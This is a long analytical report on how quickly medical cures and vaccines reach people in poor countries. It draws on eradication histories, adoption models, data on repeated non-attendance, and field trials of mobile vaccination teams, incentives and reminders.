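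Tuberculosis deaths fell by 35 percent between 2015 and 2025, against a target of 75 percent, and the rate of new cases fell by 14 percent, against a target of 50 percent. Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, reported that the fall in deaths reached a milestone set for 2020 five years late. Spending in 2025 was $6.6 billion, or 30 percent of governments' goal of $22 billion a year for 2027, and foreign donors cut their share by 14 percent. More money would help find patients, but many people carry the bacteria for decades before they fall ill, so cases would keep appearing for a long time even if every patient got treatment today. Drugs can prevent some of that illness, but in 2025 only 26 percent of people living with a tuberculosis patient received them.

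### Covid-19 vaccines: first too few doses, then too few takers

No medical product has spread faster than the Covid-19 vaccines. China and Russia began vaccinating people in 2020, before their large trials had finished. On 8 December that year, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, Britain became the first country to give the public a Covid-19 vaccine that regulators had authorised on the results of a large trial. Eleven weeks later, Ghana received the first delivery from COVAX, the scheme that the WHO, Gavi and others had set up to supply poorer countries. Four years on, about 70 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose.

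| People with at least one dose (approximate) | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 50 percent | 1 percent |
| End of 2021 | 75 percent | Under 10 percent |
| End of 2022 | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| 2024 | 80 percent | 33 percent |

Coverage in middle-income countries was between that of high-income and low-income countries. The richer middle-income countries, including China, matched the high-income group, while the poorer ones ended up at about two thirds.

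In 2021 the obstacle was supply. Before the trials had finished, rich countries had ordered enough doses to vaccinate their populations several times over. Ghana's first delivery was 600,000 doses for about 30 million people. COVAX was relying on a manufacturer in India, and in the spring of 2021 the Indian government held back exports to fight its own epidemic. The scheme had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of the year but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022.

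By then doses were no longer scarce. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses. South Africa had asked manufacturers to delay deliveries because it had more than it could use.

High-income countries took about seven months to give half their people a first dose of Covid-19 vaccine. Low-income countries had enough vaccine from January 2022, and at the same speed they would have passed half by that autumn. They had reached only about a quarter by the end of that year and have never reached half. By this rough calculation, shortage delayed them by about a year, and delivery and demand account for the much longer delay since.

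The calculation is a little unfair to the health services, because the vaccine's late arrival also reduced demand for it. By 2022 most Africans had probably caught the virus already, the dominant strain was milder, and populations were young. Many people reasonably cared more about malaria. Delivery still mattered. In rural Sierra Leone, far more people got vaccinated when teams brought doses to their villages.

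Governments also made a great difference. Rwanda, a low-income country, gave at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine to more than three quarters of its people. Neighbouring Burundi, whose government at first refused the vaccine, reached less than 1 percent.

### Lenacapavir: from approval to Africa in under six months

Lenacapavir is a drug, injected twice a year, that prevents HIV infection. It is neither a vaccine nor a cure, and its protection ends if the injections stop. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. American regulators approved it for prevention on 18 June 2025. The first shipments reached Eswatini and Zambia in November, and health workers in southern Africa began giving it outside trials on 1 December, five and a half months after approval.

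Earlier drugs for preventing HIV took much longer.

| Drug | American approval for prevention | First African milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tablet (Truvada) | July 2012 | South African approval, December 2015 | 3 years 5 months |
| Injection every two months (cabotegravir) | December 2021 | Public roll-out in Zambia, February 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| Injection every six months (lenacapavir) | June 2025 | Public roll-out in southern Africa, December 2025 | 5 months |

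Gilead, which sold sofosbuvir, also makes lenacapavir. In October 2024, eight months before lenacapavir was approved, it licensed six generic manufacturers to supply 120 countries, whereas its hepatitis C licences had come nine months after sofosbuvir's approval. Lenacapavir's American list price is about $28,000 a year. In September 2025 two Indian companies agreed to sell a generic for about $40 a year from 2027. The licence leaves out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four took part in the trials.

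The quick arrival of the first lenacapavir doses in Africa is weak evidence of how soon most people at risk will have the drug. The first shipments contained only about a thousand doses. International donors planned in 2025 to reach up to 2 million people over three years, while about 1.3 million people catch HIV each year. Lenacapavir also has a problem similar to the one with hepatitis C drugs, because healthy people have to decide they are at risk, take an HIV test and come back every six months.

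## Turning the histories into an estimate of time

A forecaster can estimate how long a new cure will take to reach nearly everyone by comparing how many years earlier cases took. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, belongs among those cases too. It is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated, and its global programme is the only one that met its first official deadline.

### Rinderpest

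Rinderpest, a virus related to measles, gave cattle and buffalo fever, mouth sores and diarrhoea. It killed 10 to 90 percent of the cattle in African outbreaks, according to a special issue of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *EMPRES Transboundary Animal Diseases Bulletin* (2011). Our World in Data's *How rinderpest was eradicated* (2018) reports that after the disease reached Ethiopia, more than 90 percent of the country's cattle died. Farmers lost meat, manure and the animals that pulled their ploughs. A drought came at the same time, and by one estimate a third of Ethiopians died between 1888 and 1891.

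Some countries eliminated rinderpest before a good vaccine existed. European Russia did so by 1908, largely by slaughtering every herd with an infected animal, a method that can't be used on human patients. In 1948 delegates from 32 countries met in Nairobi and agreed that eradicating the disease from Africa was practical and should begin without delay. In 1960 the English veterinary scientist Walter Plowright developed a cheap vaccine that gave lifelong immunity.

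Between 1962 and 1976, 22 African countries tried to vaccinate all their cattle every year for three years. This brought rinderpest largely under control, but three or four pockets of infection survived, which governments did not officially recognise. In the early 1980s the disease spread across sub-Saharan Africa again and killed at least $500 million worth of livestock. As with yaws, the campaign had removed most of the cases and then stopped.

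A second African campaign began in 1986. Its managers eventually realised that mass vaccination was masking the signs of outbreaks, and that blood tests could not tell a vaccinated cow from one that had been infected. They gradually switched to searching for cases and vaccinating where they found them. A new version of the vaccine kept for a month or more without refrigeration, so herding communities' own animal health workers could carry it into areas with fighting. In 1994 the FAO launched a global programme with a deadline of 2010. The last outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, vaccination ended in 2006, and international bodies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

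The last rinderpest outbreak came 53 years after the Nairobi meeting, 41 years after Plowright's vaccine and 7 years after the global programme began. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, which is about a related disease of sheep and goats, counts 50 years from the first African programme to the declaration that rinderpest was eradicated. The 2010 deadline was realistic partly because planners set it 34 years after the vaccine appeared, when much of the work was done.

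### Durations and missed targets

The first six rows below measure progress by the fall in a disease's cases, and the rest by the share of people who have received a vaccine or drug. "At most" means the records give only a date by which the threshold had already been passed. A dash marks a group with no target of its own.

| Case and start date | Years to half | Years to 90 percent | Years to the end | Official target and outcome |
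|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, intensified programme, 1967 | No reliable count | No reliable count | 11 | End of 1976, missed by ten months |
| Rinderpest, global programme, 1994 | No reliable count | No reliable count | 7 | 2010, met |
| Yaws, mass treatment, 1952 | At most 12 | At most 12 | Not reached after 74 | 2020, missed |
| Malaria, global programme, 1955 | No reliable count | No reliable count | Not reached after 71 | Goal dropped in 1969 |
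| Polio, global campaign, 1988 | At most 12 | At most 12 | Not reached after 38 | 2000, missed |
| Guinea worm, 1986 | At most 9 | At most 9 | Not reached after 40 | 1995, missed |
| Measles vaccine, first dose, 1963 | At most 37 | Not reached after 62 | Not reached | Every child by 1990, missed |
| Tuberculosis drugs, 1950s | At most 70 | Not reached after about 70 | Not reached | 35 percent fewer deaths by 2020, missed by five years |
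| Hepatitis C tablets, world, 2013 | Not reached after 11 | Not reached | Not reached | 2030, not yet due |
| Hepatitis C tablets, Egypt, 2013 | About 5 | About 8 | Not reached | – |
| Covid-19 vaccine, high-income countries, 2020 | Under 1 | Not reached after 4 | Not reached | – |
| Covid-19 vaccine, low-income countries, 2020 | Not reached after 4 | Not reached | Not reached | 2 billion doses by end of 2021, missed |

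Averaging only the finished campaigns, smallpox (11 years) and rinderpest (7 years), gives 9 years, which is misleading because it leaves out the four campaigns that have not reached zero. Statisticians call these unfinished cases censored, meaning we know only that they will take longer than they have so far. The six durations are 7 years, 11 years, and four that are all above 38, so the median is more than 38 years, though nobody can yet say by how much.

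The table also shows that early progress is a poor guide to how long eradication will take. Cases of yaws, polio and Guinea worm each fell by at least 90 percent within 12 years, but none of the three diseases has been eradicated.

Target dates have been poor forecasts. *Rethinking disease eradication* (Gebre, 2021) describes how the World Health Assembly resolved in 1991 to eradicate Guinea worm by the end of 1995, before several countries had finished counting their cases. Ethiopia completed its national search only in 1994, and Sudan was at war. Countries reported 152,814 cases in the target year. Later targets were 2009, 2015 and 2020, and the current one is 2030.

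Polio's target date moved from 2000 to 2005, then to 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2026. Some of these dates were for stopping the wild virus and others for certifying that it had gone. Most of the new dates were two to five years away when officials announced them, so the official target has been a few years off for a quarter of a century. Klepac and colleagues note that donors want a deadline before they commit money, and grow tired when a campaign overruns. That gives planners a reason to choose an early date, so a target year is better evidence of what a campaign needs to promise than of when it will finish.

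### The S-shaped curve

The usual model for the spread of a new product is the logistic curve, which assumes that people who have the product pass it on, or pass on the news of it, to people who don't. If c is coverage, t is time in years and k is a constant for the speed of the spread, then

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the year in which coverage reaches half. The curve is easier to use after turning coverage into odds, the number of people reached for each person not reached. At 10 percent coverage the odds are 1 to 9, at 90 percent they are 9 to 1, and at 99 percent they are 99 to 1. On a logistic curve the odds multiply by the same factor every year.

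Suppose coverage takes 10 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The odds multiply by 81, so k is ln(81) / 10, or about 0.44 per year. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 11, which takes ln(11) / 0.44, or about 5.5 years. Reaching 99.9 percent takes another 5.3 years. On this curve the last 10 percent of people are hardly a problem, because each tenfold cut in the share not yet reached takes about as long as the one before.

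Coverage of the first dose of measles vaccine rose from 71 percent in 2000 to a peak of 86 percent in about 2019. A logistic curve through those two points gives 89 percent in 2025, 90 percent in 2027 and 99 percent in about 2076. Actual coverage in 2025 was 84 percent. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, but coverage of routine vaccines had been flat for a decade before it.

For an infection, the matching assumption is that cases fall by the same percentage each year. Polio cases fell by about 40 percent a year between 1988 and 2000. At that rate, there would have been less than one case a year by about 2013, but there were 52 in 2025.

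The same method happens to work better for Guinea worm. Cases fell by about 29 percent a year between 1986 and 1995, and at that rate there would have been four or five in 2025, when the true number was ten. But in 2015, just before the campaign stalled, there were only 22 cases, compared with about 145 expected from that trend. For both diseases, the starting figures are estimates and the later ones are counts of reported cases, so the early falls may look steeper than they were.

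### When some people are harder to reach

To see why the end takes so long, suppose some people are harder to reach than others. A health service reaches each person at a steady rate of r per year, and r differs from person to person. Someone with a rate of 1 waits one year on average, and someone with a rate of 0.1 waits ten. The chance that a person is still waiting after t years is e^(−rt).

If everyone has the same rate, the share of the population still unreached shrinks by the same proportion every year. Now let the rates vary, so that many people have low rates and a few have high ones. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, in which a rate r has density (1/m)e^(−r/m) and m is the average rate. To find the share still unreached, multiply each person's chance of still waiting by the density and add up over all rates:

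∫ e^(−rt) × (1/m) e^(−r/m) dr = 1 / (1 + mt)

If coverage reaches 90 percent in 9 years, then 1 + 9m is 10 and m is 1. Coverage reaches 99 percent when 1 + t is 100, which is after 99 years.

The health service works just as hard throughout, but its progress slows because it reaches the people who are easy to reach early, and those who remain have lower rates. After nine years, the people still waiting have an average rate of 0.1, a tenth of the starting average. The service took one year to reach half of everyone, but it would need ten more years to reach half of those still waiting.

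Every curve in the next table is set to pass through 90 percent at nine years. The middle row uses a milder spread of rates, with very few people close to zero, and the share unreached is 1 / (1 + mt/2)².

| How people's rates vary | Years to half | Years to 90 percent | Years to 99 percent | Years to 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Mildly | 1.7 | 9 | 37 | 127 |
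| Exponentially | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |

The date at which coverage passes 90 percent isn't enough to tell which row applies, and the time to reach 99 percent differs by a factor of more than five across the rows. The early part of the curve gives a clue, because unequal rates make the start faster. A cure that reaches half the people very quickly and then slows is following one of the lower rows. Real rates may not follow the exponential distribution, and over 99 years they would change anyway as countries got richer or fell into war. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about extrapolation but not as a forecast for 2125.

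### Repeated rounds

Many programmes deliver in rounds, such as yearly vaccination campaigns or mass drug administration. If each round reaches a share c of people, and missing one round doesn't affect the chance of missing another, the share missed by all n rounds is (1 − c)ⁿ. Three rounds that each reach 90 percent of people would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But if the same 5 percent of people miss every round, the share missed will never fall below 5 percent, however many rounds there are.

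Real programmes fall somewhere between these extremes. *Measuring and modelling the effects of systematic non-adherence to mass drug administration* (Dyson, Stolk and colleagues, 2017) uses attendance records from drug rounds against two parasitic worm diseases to estimate the correlation in attendance between rounds. The correlation is 0 if attending one round makes a person no more or less likely to attend the next, and 1 if exactly the same people come every time. In Haiti, where three rounds reached 60, 62 and 68 percent of people, the correlation was 0.54 between the first two rounds and 0.30 between the first and third. The estimates were 0.33 for Burundi and 0.31 for Nigeria and Cameroon. In Egypt the estimate rose from 0.28 after two rounds to 0.45 after five, perhaps because people settle into a habit of attending or staying away.

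All the estimates lay between 0.28 and 0.54, a fairly narrow range for different countries, years and drugs, though they come from only four datasets. Dyson and colleagues also built a model in which each person has their own fixed chance of taking part. With a correlation of 0.4 and 90 percent coverage in each round, that model gives the middle row below.

| Share missed by every round so far | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
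|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds are independent | 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | Almost nobody |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 10 percent | 4.6 percent | 2.8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| The same 5 percent always miss | 10 percent | 5.3 percent | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent |

At 70 percent coverage, which is more typical, the gap is wider. If rounds were independent, two would reach 90 percent of people at least once and four would reach 99 percent. With a correlation of 0.4, the model gives four rounds for 90 percent and 38 for 99 percent. At one round a year, reaching 99 percent takes between nine and ten times as long as reaching 90 percent, not far from the eleven times that the exponential formula gives.

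### How often the same people miss out

The largest set of individual records comes from a deworming trial on the Kenyan coast. Oswald, Kepha and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of individual non-treatment during multiple rounds of mass drug administration*, followed 36,327 people through four rounds between 2015 and 2017, mostly delivered house to house. The first round missed 33 percent of children and 41 percent of adults. If each later round had missed the same share, regardless of who had been missed before, about 1 percent of children and 3 percent of adults would have missed all four. Instead, 13 percent of children and 19 percent of adults had no treatment on record.

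Later rounds did worse than the first, which explains some of the difference. In the records, people who missed one round were also more likely to miss the next, with odds 5.6 times as high for adults and 3.6 times as high for children. But Oswald and colleagues counted a missing record as a missed treatment, and some of those people may have moved away or taken the drug without anyone writing it down. The link between rounds weakened when the researchers left out people whose records stopped.

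*Prevalence and Determinants of Never Treatment During Mass Drug Administration* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) pooled 18 studies of the drugs against lymphatic filariasis, a mosquito-borne worm infection that causes severe swelling of the limbs. Among 24,940 people, 26 percent said they had never taken the drugs. The share was 27 percent in places with up to five rounds of treatment and 19 percent in places with more than ten. In one Indian study, 16.5 percent of people had never taken them after 18 rounds. If each of those rounds had independently reached 65 percent of people, the programme's minimum target, fewer than ten people in a billion would have missed them all.

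Das and colleagues rate the certainty of these pooled figures as very low. The figures depend on people remembering whether they took tablets years ago, and the results of individual studies ranged from under 3 percent to 66 percent. A table in *Persons 'never treated' in mass drug administration for lymphatic filariasis* shows how much the survey method can matter. In American Samoa, after the same seven rounds of treatment, surveys found that the share of people who had never been treated was 6 percent in 2007, 31 percent in 2014 and 58 percent in 2016. The 2014 survey covered only workplaces, and the three surveys sampled different ages. *Non-adherence to ivermectin in onchocerciasis-endemic communities with persistent infection* gives a lower figure from Ghana, where 29 percent of people had missed the latest round of treatment against river blindness but only 5 percent had missed every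 round.

*Measuring the Performance of Vaccination Programs Using Cross-Sectional Surveys* (Lessler, Metcalf and colleagues, 2011) is the clearest attempt to measure the problem for vaccines. It combines the number of measles doses each country had given out with household surveys of which children were vaccinated. Older children had been through more campaigns, so coverage should have climbed steeply with age if each campaign reached new children. Where it levelled off, some children had probably never had a chance of vaccination. The estimated share of such children was 7 percent in Ghana, 23 percent in Madagascar and 31 percent in Sierra Leone.

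A programme that cannot reach 31 percent of children can never cover 90 percent, however many doses it hands out. Official figures did not show this problem. Sierra Leone's campaigns in 2003 and 2006 reported covering 93 and 101 percent of the children they aimed for, while Lessler and colleagues estimated 66 and 68 percent. The surveys date from 2008 and 2009, when Sierra Leone was recovering from a civil war, so these estimates are not permanent limits.

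More recent campaigns give a mixed picture:

- In Zambia in 2020, a measles campaign missed 31 percent of eligible children. Children who had never had the basic routine vaccines were 2.8 times as likely to miss it as fully vaccinated children, according to *Challenges Addressing Inequalities in Measles Vaccine Coverage in Zambia*.
- In Lilongwe, Malawi, in 2017, a campaign missed 52 percent of the children without a routine measles dose and 40 percent of those who had one. *Proportion of children aged 9–59 months reached* puts the first figure anywhere between 35 and 68 percent, so the gap could be chance.
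- In five Indian districts, campaigns between 2017 and 2019 reached 46 to 95 percent of the children whom routine services had missed. Afterwards fewer than 7 percent of children in any district had no measles dose, compared with up to 28 percent before, according to *Added value of the measles-rubella supplementary immunization activity*.

The Indian result shows that a well-run campaign can reach people whom earlier efforts missed. Samoa had a similar success in 2018, when one round of drugs cut the share of people who had never been treated from 14 to 3 percent. It is unclear how common such successes are, because few programmes check whether they are reaching new people. *Insights from 25 Years of Measles and Measles–Rubella Vaccination Campaigns* found only 19 campaign reports from the WHO's African region since 2001 that gave the number of previously unvaccinated children reached.

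Repeated missing is therefore large in most places where researchers have looked for it, but it varies too much for a forecaster to apply one country's figure to another. A correlation of about 0.4 is a reasonable starting guess where nobody has measured it.

### Faults in the method

Eight eradication campaigns are very few to learn from. Gebre lists seven against human diseases, which are the five in the table and early efforts against hookworm and yellow fever. Rinderpest is the eighth, and two of the eight succeeded. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. They are also not independent, since the same agencies ran several of them and staff moved from one to the next.

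Health agencies choose diseases for eradication campaigns that look feasible to eradicate. Gebre lists the usual tests, which include a tool that stops transmission, a practical way to diagnose the infection and the absence of an animal host. An ordinary disease would fail at least one of them, so the record of these campaigns probably gives too optimistic a picture of other diseases. The sample of drugs and vaccines may be biased the other way. Measles and tuberculosis are well documented partly because they still kill people, while a product that spread quickly and without trouble would leave researchers little to study.

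Eradication is also a stricter goal than coverage. Polio cases have not reached zero in 38 years, but a cure that reached 99.9 percent of patients would be considered a great success. Gebre, who has worked on Guinea worm since 1992, points out that Ethiopia has had only a handful of human cases a year for two decades. He argues that countries would have finished much sooner if they had aimed for the looser goal of elimination as a public health problem. The years to the end in the table are therefore a poor guide to when most patients will have a cure.

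The fall in cases, by contrast, can overstate coverage. Cases of an infection can fall by 90 percent while coverage is well below 90 percent, because vaccinated people also protect some unvaccinated people. For a cancer or diabetes, the rows that count people reached are the better guide.

### The resulting ranges

The ranges below are for a cure that works well and is needed in poor countries. The middle column gives the time from the start of a serious campaign with money and political support, and the next column gives the time from the first usable product.

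| Threshold | With a strong campaign | Through ordinary health care | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 to 5 years | 15 to 40 years | Fairly firm |
| 90 percent | 8 to 15 years | 50 years or more, if ever | Moderately firm |
| 99 percent | 15 years or more, with no reliable upper limit | No example | Weak |

The estimates of the time taken to reach half of people are the most reliable, because they don't depend on assumptions about the shape of the curve. Egypt's hepatitis C programme and the Covid-19 vaccines in rich countries were among the fastest. The measles vaccine, which took up to 37 years, and the hepatitis C tablets, which had reached only a fifth of patients after 11 years, were among the slowest. A country with few clinics could take longer than 40 years, and low-income countries have still not given half their people a Covid-19 vaccine.

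The lower figure for 90 percent comes mainly from Egypt, with some support from the early falls in yaws, polio and Guinea worm. Egypt had unusual advantages, so 8 years is close to the best a forecaster should expect for a whole country. The world as a whole has always been slower than its fastest country. The 50-year figure comes from routine childhood vaccines. The first dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine reached 90 percent of infants in 2025, 51 years after the WHO launched its immunisation programme, and measles vaccine has not yet reached that level.

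The range of estimates for reaching 99 percent depends almost entirely on how unevenly a health service reaches people. If reaching 90 percent takes 8 years, as it did in Egypt, reaching 99 percent would take 16 years with equal rates, 33 with the milder spread, and 88 with the exponential one. Polio cases fell by more than 99 percent within 12 years, but polio is an infection, and it had a vaccine and a worldwide campaign. None of the drugs or vaccines in the table has reached 99 percent of the people in the world who need it, so any date for that threshold is an extrapolation.

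## Finding out who is missed, and what reaches them

How long a new cure takes to reach 99 percent of people depends mostly on the people health services keep missing. Childhood vaccination is the best way to study them, because the WHO and UNICEF publish coverage estimates for almost every country each year. A cure for a disease common in poor villages would depend on many of the same clinics and nurses.

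### The children without a first dose

The world had 13.5 million zero-dose children in 2025, down from 14.2 million in 2024. *The state of global immunisation in eight charts* (Geddes, 2026) reports that about 70 percent live in the 57 lower-income countries that Gavi supports. More than half live in fragile or conflict-hit places, which have about a third of the world's children, so a child there is at least twice as likely to be zero-dose as a child elsewhere.

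WHO's *Immunization coverage* also counts about 6 million children who started the basic vaccines but did not finish them. Around 53 percent of the children in these two groups live in ten countries, four in Africa (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and six in Asia (India, Pakistan, Indonesia, the Philippines, Afghanistan and Yemen).

*Progress towards measles elimination* (Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) reports that first-dose measles coverage worldwide has been stuck since 2010, when it was 84 percent. Trends differ by region. South-East Asia rose from 61 percent in 2000 to 96 percent in 2024, while the Americas fell from 93 to 88 percent. Africa reached 72 percent in 2009 and was at 71 percent in 2024. Coverage in 2024 averaged 64 percent in fragile or conflict-hit countries and 90 percent in more stable ones.

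About 20.8 million children missed the first measles dose in 2025. Of these, 7.3 million had received at least one earlier vaccine and then dropped out, and the rest were zero-dose children. So about a third of the children who missed the measles dose had already seen a health worker who could vaccinate them.

Some countries have made fast progress, including India, where the number of zero-dose children fell from 1.59 million in 2023 to 679,000 in 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *India no longer among top 10 countries with most unvaccinated children*. But such figures are getting harder to check. Countries submitted only 18 national vaccination surveys for the latest estimates, compared with 50 in 2024, and without surveys the agencies have to rely on clinics' own counts, which can be badly wrong.

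### Five causes and their signs

An unvaccinated child looks the same in the statistics whatever the reason, but the right remedy depends on that reason. A programme that picks the wrong remedy can waste a lot of money.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Children have had no doses at all, and many people come when a team arrives | Mobile teams |
| Cost in time or money | Children start the course and drop out | Reliable opening hours, small rewards |
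| Distrust | People decline a free dose offered close to home | Talks with local leaders, public meetings |
| Insecurity | Coverage of several vaccines drops sharply in one area within a year or so | Negotiated access, short visits |
| Illness nobody has detected | Tests of people who feel well find many more cases than clinics report | Active searching, better tests |

**Distance.** The WHO treats a missing first dose as a sign that a family has no access to health services. In Sierra Leone in late 2021, the average person had to travel three and a half hours each way to get a Covid-19 vaccine, at a cost of more than a week's wages. Information about vaccine safety does not remove that obstacle.

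A mother who brings her baby for a first injection can get to the clinic and does not reject vaccines. If she stops coming, the more likely reason is the time or money it takes to return. *Association of community engagement with vaccination confidence and uptake* reports a 2019 survey in Sierra Leone in which 97 percent of children had received the first dose of a five-disease vaccine but 81 percent had received the third. Only 3 percent of caregivers said they had refused a vaccine, while 19 percent said they had delayed one. Clinics can also cause drop-out, since parents who walk to one and find no nurse may not try again.

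**Distrust.** What people tell interviewers is a poor guide to whether they will accept a vaccine. Researchers surveyed people in remote villages in Sierra Leone and later brought them Covid-19 vaccine. Of those who had said they were unwilling but came to the village meeting, 54 percent got vaccinated, compared with 39 percent of those who had said they were willing but skipped it. The meeting may not have changed any minds, because people who attend meetings may already be more open to persuasion. A better sign of distrust is whether people turn down a free dose when a nurse is a short walk away.

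Falling coverage in a country with plenty of clinics can also be a sign of distrust, but it isn't enough to establish it. South Africa's coverage of the first diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis dose has fallen 20 percentage points since 2019. UNICEF lists hesitancy as one explanation for such declines in richer countries, alongside weaker political commitment and structural problems.

**Insecurity.** A large change in vaccination coverage within a year suggests a change in security, because opinions and roads seldom change that fast. Syria's coverage fell 6 percentage points for the first diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis dose and 12 for measles in a single year. Sudan's rose 35 and 22 points in 2025, although its war went on, because health workers could reach more places. Within one district, insecurity is harder to identify because, as polio teams in Pakistan have found, the records can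 be blank both where an area was closed and where a family refused.

Undetected illness makes it harder to find everyone who needs a cure. For example, a clinic's records don't identify people with undiagnosed hepatitis C who feel well. Routine vaccines don't have this problem because every child needs them.

A person can be missed for several reasons. Field trials show that a programme often learns about the second only after it has dealt with the first.

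### Taking the vaccine to the village

Meriggi, Voors and colleagues (2024), in *Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone*, tested taking Covid-19 vaccines to remote villages. They listed villages more than five miles from any clinic offering the vaccine, picked 150 at random, and assigned 100 to receive a visit in March or April 2022. The other 50 served as a comparison.

A team first asked the village leaders for permission and held an evening meeting, when people were back from their farms. Nurses then came with the vaccine, often by motorcycle or boat, and ran a clinic in the middle of the village from sunrise to sunset for two or three days.

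By the end, 30 percent of adults in the visited villages had had a dose. The researchers estimated the effect at 26 percentage points, which is a little high because the visited villages happened to start at 9.5 percent and the comparison villages at 6.2 percent. The rise within the visited villages was about 21 points, still a large change for three days' work. The clinics also drew people nobody had counted, including 12 or 13 per village from neighbouring villages, which is further evidence that distance had been keeping people away.

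The visits cost about $33 per person vaccinated, not counting the vaccine, which was donated. Transport was the largest item at 38 percent. Without the one-off cost of training staff, they would have cost about $23 per person, and less still if the same trip delivered other services, such as childhood vaccines.

Yet 70 percent of adults were unvaccinated after a nurse had spent two or three days within a short walk of their homes. In two villages the leaders refused the visit or advised people against the vaccine. In five others, more than half of adults were vaccinated. Even among people who had said they were willing and came to the meeting, about a third did not get vaccinated. Covid-19 seemed a minor threat in rural West Africa by 2022, so more people would probably take a cure for a disease they feared.

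### Lentils and cash

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010), in *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, separated distance from cost more cleanly. They worked in a poor part of Rajasthan where under 2 percent of young children were fully immunised, and where 45 percent of the government nurses responsible for vaccination were absent on any given workday. They divided 134 villages at random into three groups:

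- In 30 villages, a nurse held a vaccination camp on the same day every month, and a social worker told mothers about it.
- In another 30, the same camps also gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit, worth about three quarters of a day's wage, and a set of metal plates when the child finished the course.
- The remaining 74 villages had only the usual services.

After about 18 months, 18 percent of children aged one to three were fully immunised in the villages with camps, 39 percent in those with camps and lentils, and 6 percent in those with neither. Roughly three quarters of children in both kinds of camp village had at least one injection, so the lentils made no difference to how many started, but they did get more parents to return for later injections. The researchers concluded that parents had no strong objection to vaccines and were putting off a small chore.

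The lentils also lowered the cost per fully immunised child, from $56 in the plain camps to $28 in the camps with lentils, because the nurse's wages were spread over about three times as many injections. (The article's abstract swaps these two costs.) These averages include children who would have been immunised anyway, 6 in every 100. Leaving them out gives a rough cost per extra immunised child of $84 without lentils and $33 with them.

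In north-west Nigeria, a charity called New Incentives pays parents cash each time they bring a baby for a routine vaccine. IDinsight's *Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Routine Childhood Immunizations* describes a trial around 167 government clinics between 2017 and 2020. Parents at 84 of them could collect up to $11. A final survey of 5,173 children found that those near these 84 clinics were 27 percentage points more likely to be fully immunised than those near the other clinics. Some of the effect came from the programme's staff checking vaccine stocks and pressing clinics to reorder. Clinics with the programme were 18 points less likely to report having run out.

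GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) analyses the same programme. GiveWell evaluates charities and has directed more than $120 million to this one, so it has a stake in the result, though it publishes its doubts in detail. It initially assumed that 39 percent of children would be vaccinated without the programme and that the cash would add 22 percentage points.

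| Programme | Coverage without it | Coverage with it | Still left out | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mobile teams | 6 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent | $33 |
| Rajasthan, monthly camps | 6 percent | 18 percent | 82 percent | about $84 |
| Rajasthan, camps with lentils | 6 percent | 39 percent | 61 percent | about $33 |
| Nigeria, cash (GiveWell's early assumption) | 39 percent | 61 percent | 39 percent | about $100, in one state at larger scale |

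The costs are only loosely comparable, because one dose for an adult takes less work than five visits with a baby. All four programmes raised coverage substantially, but none raised it to two thirds.

Money does not help everywhere. *Systematic Review on the Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Child Health* found three studies in sub-Saharan Africa that measured vaccination, and the cash made no clear difference in any of them. In one, from Zimbabwe, 66 percent of children had complete records at the start. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence* suggests that the cash made no clear difference there because mobile teams were already bringing vaccines to many families, so travel was not the obstacle. Some families also received the money without meeting the conditions.

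### Messages on their own

Messages are much cheaper than nurses on motorcycles, and researchers have tested them far more often. Meriggi and colleagues reviewed 144 randomised trials, which tested 235 ways of raising vaccination rates. Half of the 235 were nudges or reminders by text, telephone or post, and over a third of the 235 had no significant effect. Of the trials, 83 percent took place in high-income countries, and only three dealt with access in a poor country. Text reminders in the United States and pre-booked appointments in Italy added between 0 and 3.5 percentage points to Covid-19 vaccination rates.

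The Sierra Leone trial also tested persuasion. In half of the visited villages, staff called at up to 20 randomly chosen houses to talk privately about the vaccine. People in those houses were no more likely to get vaccinated than their neighbours. The staff may have put little effort into the visits, or the neighbours may have heard the same arguments second-hand.

*Use of community engagement interventions to improve child immunisation* reports similarly disappointing results. A poster-and-stamp system for tracking children's vaccinations in Ethiopia did not raise the share who got all three doses of the basic vaccines, and training religious and traditional leaders in Nigeria had no measurable effect.

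Reminders can still be worth sending, because a text message costs almost nothing and a gain of two percentage points in a large country is a lot of children. They help people who have a clinic nearby and forget to go. In the Sierra Leone villages, a reminder would not have shortened the seven-hour round trip.

### Do the effects last at scale?

New Incentives grew from about 70,000 children in three Nigerian states in 2020 to about 1.5 million in nine states in 2023, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025). GiveWell now expects the cash to raise vaccination coverage by 9 to 18 percentage points, less than the trial found, mainly because more parents vaccinate their children anyway. Coverage without the programme is about 40 to 70 percent where it operates, so even adding the highest figures gives only 88 percent.

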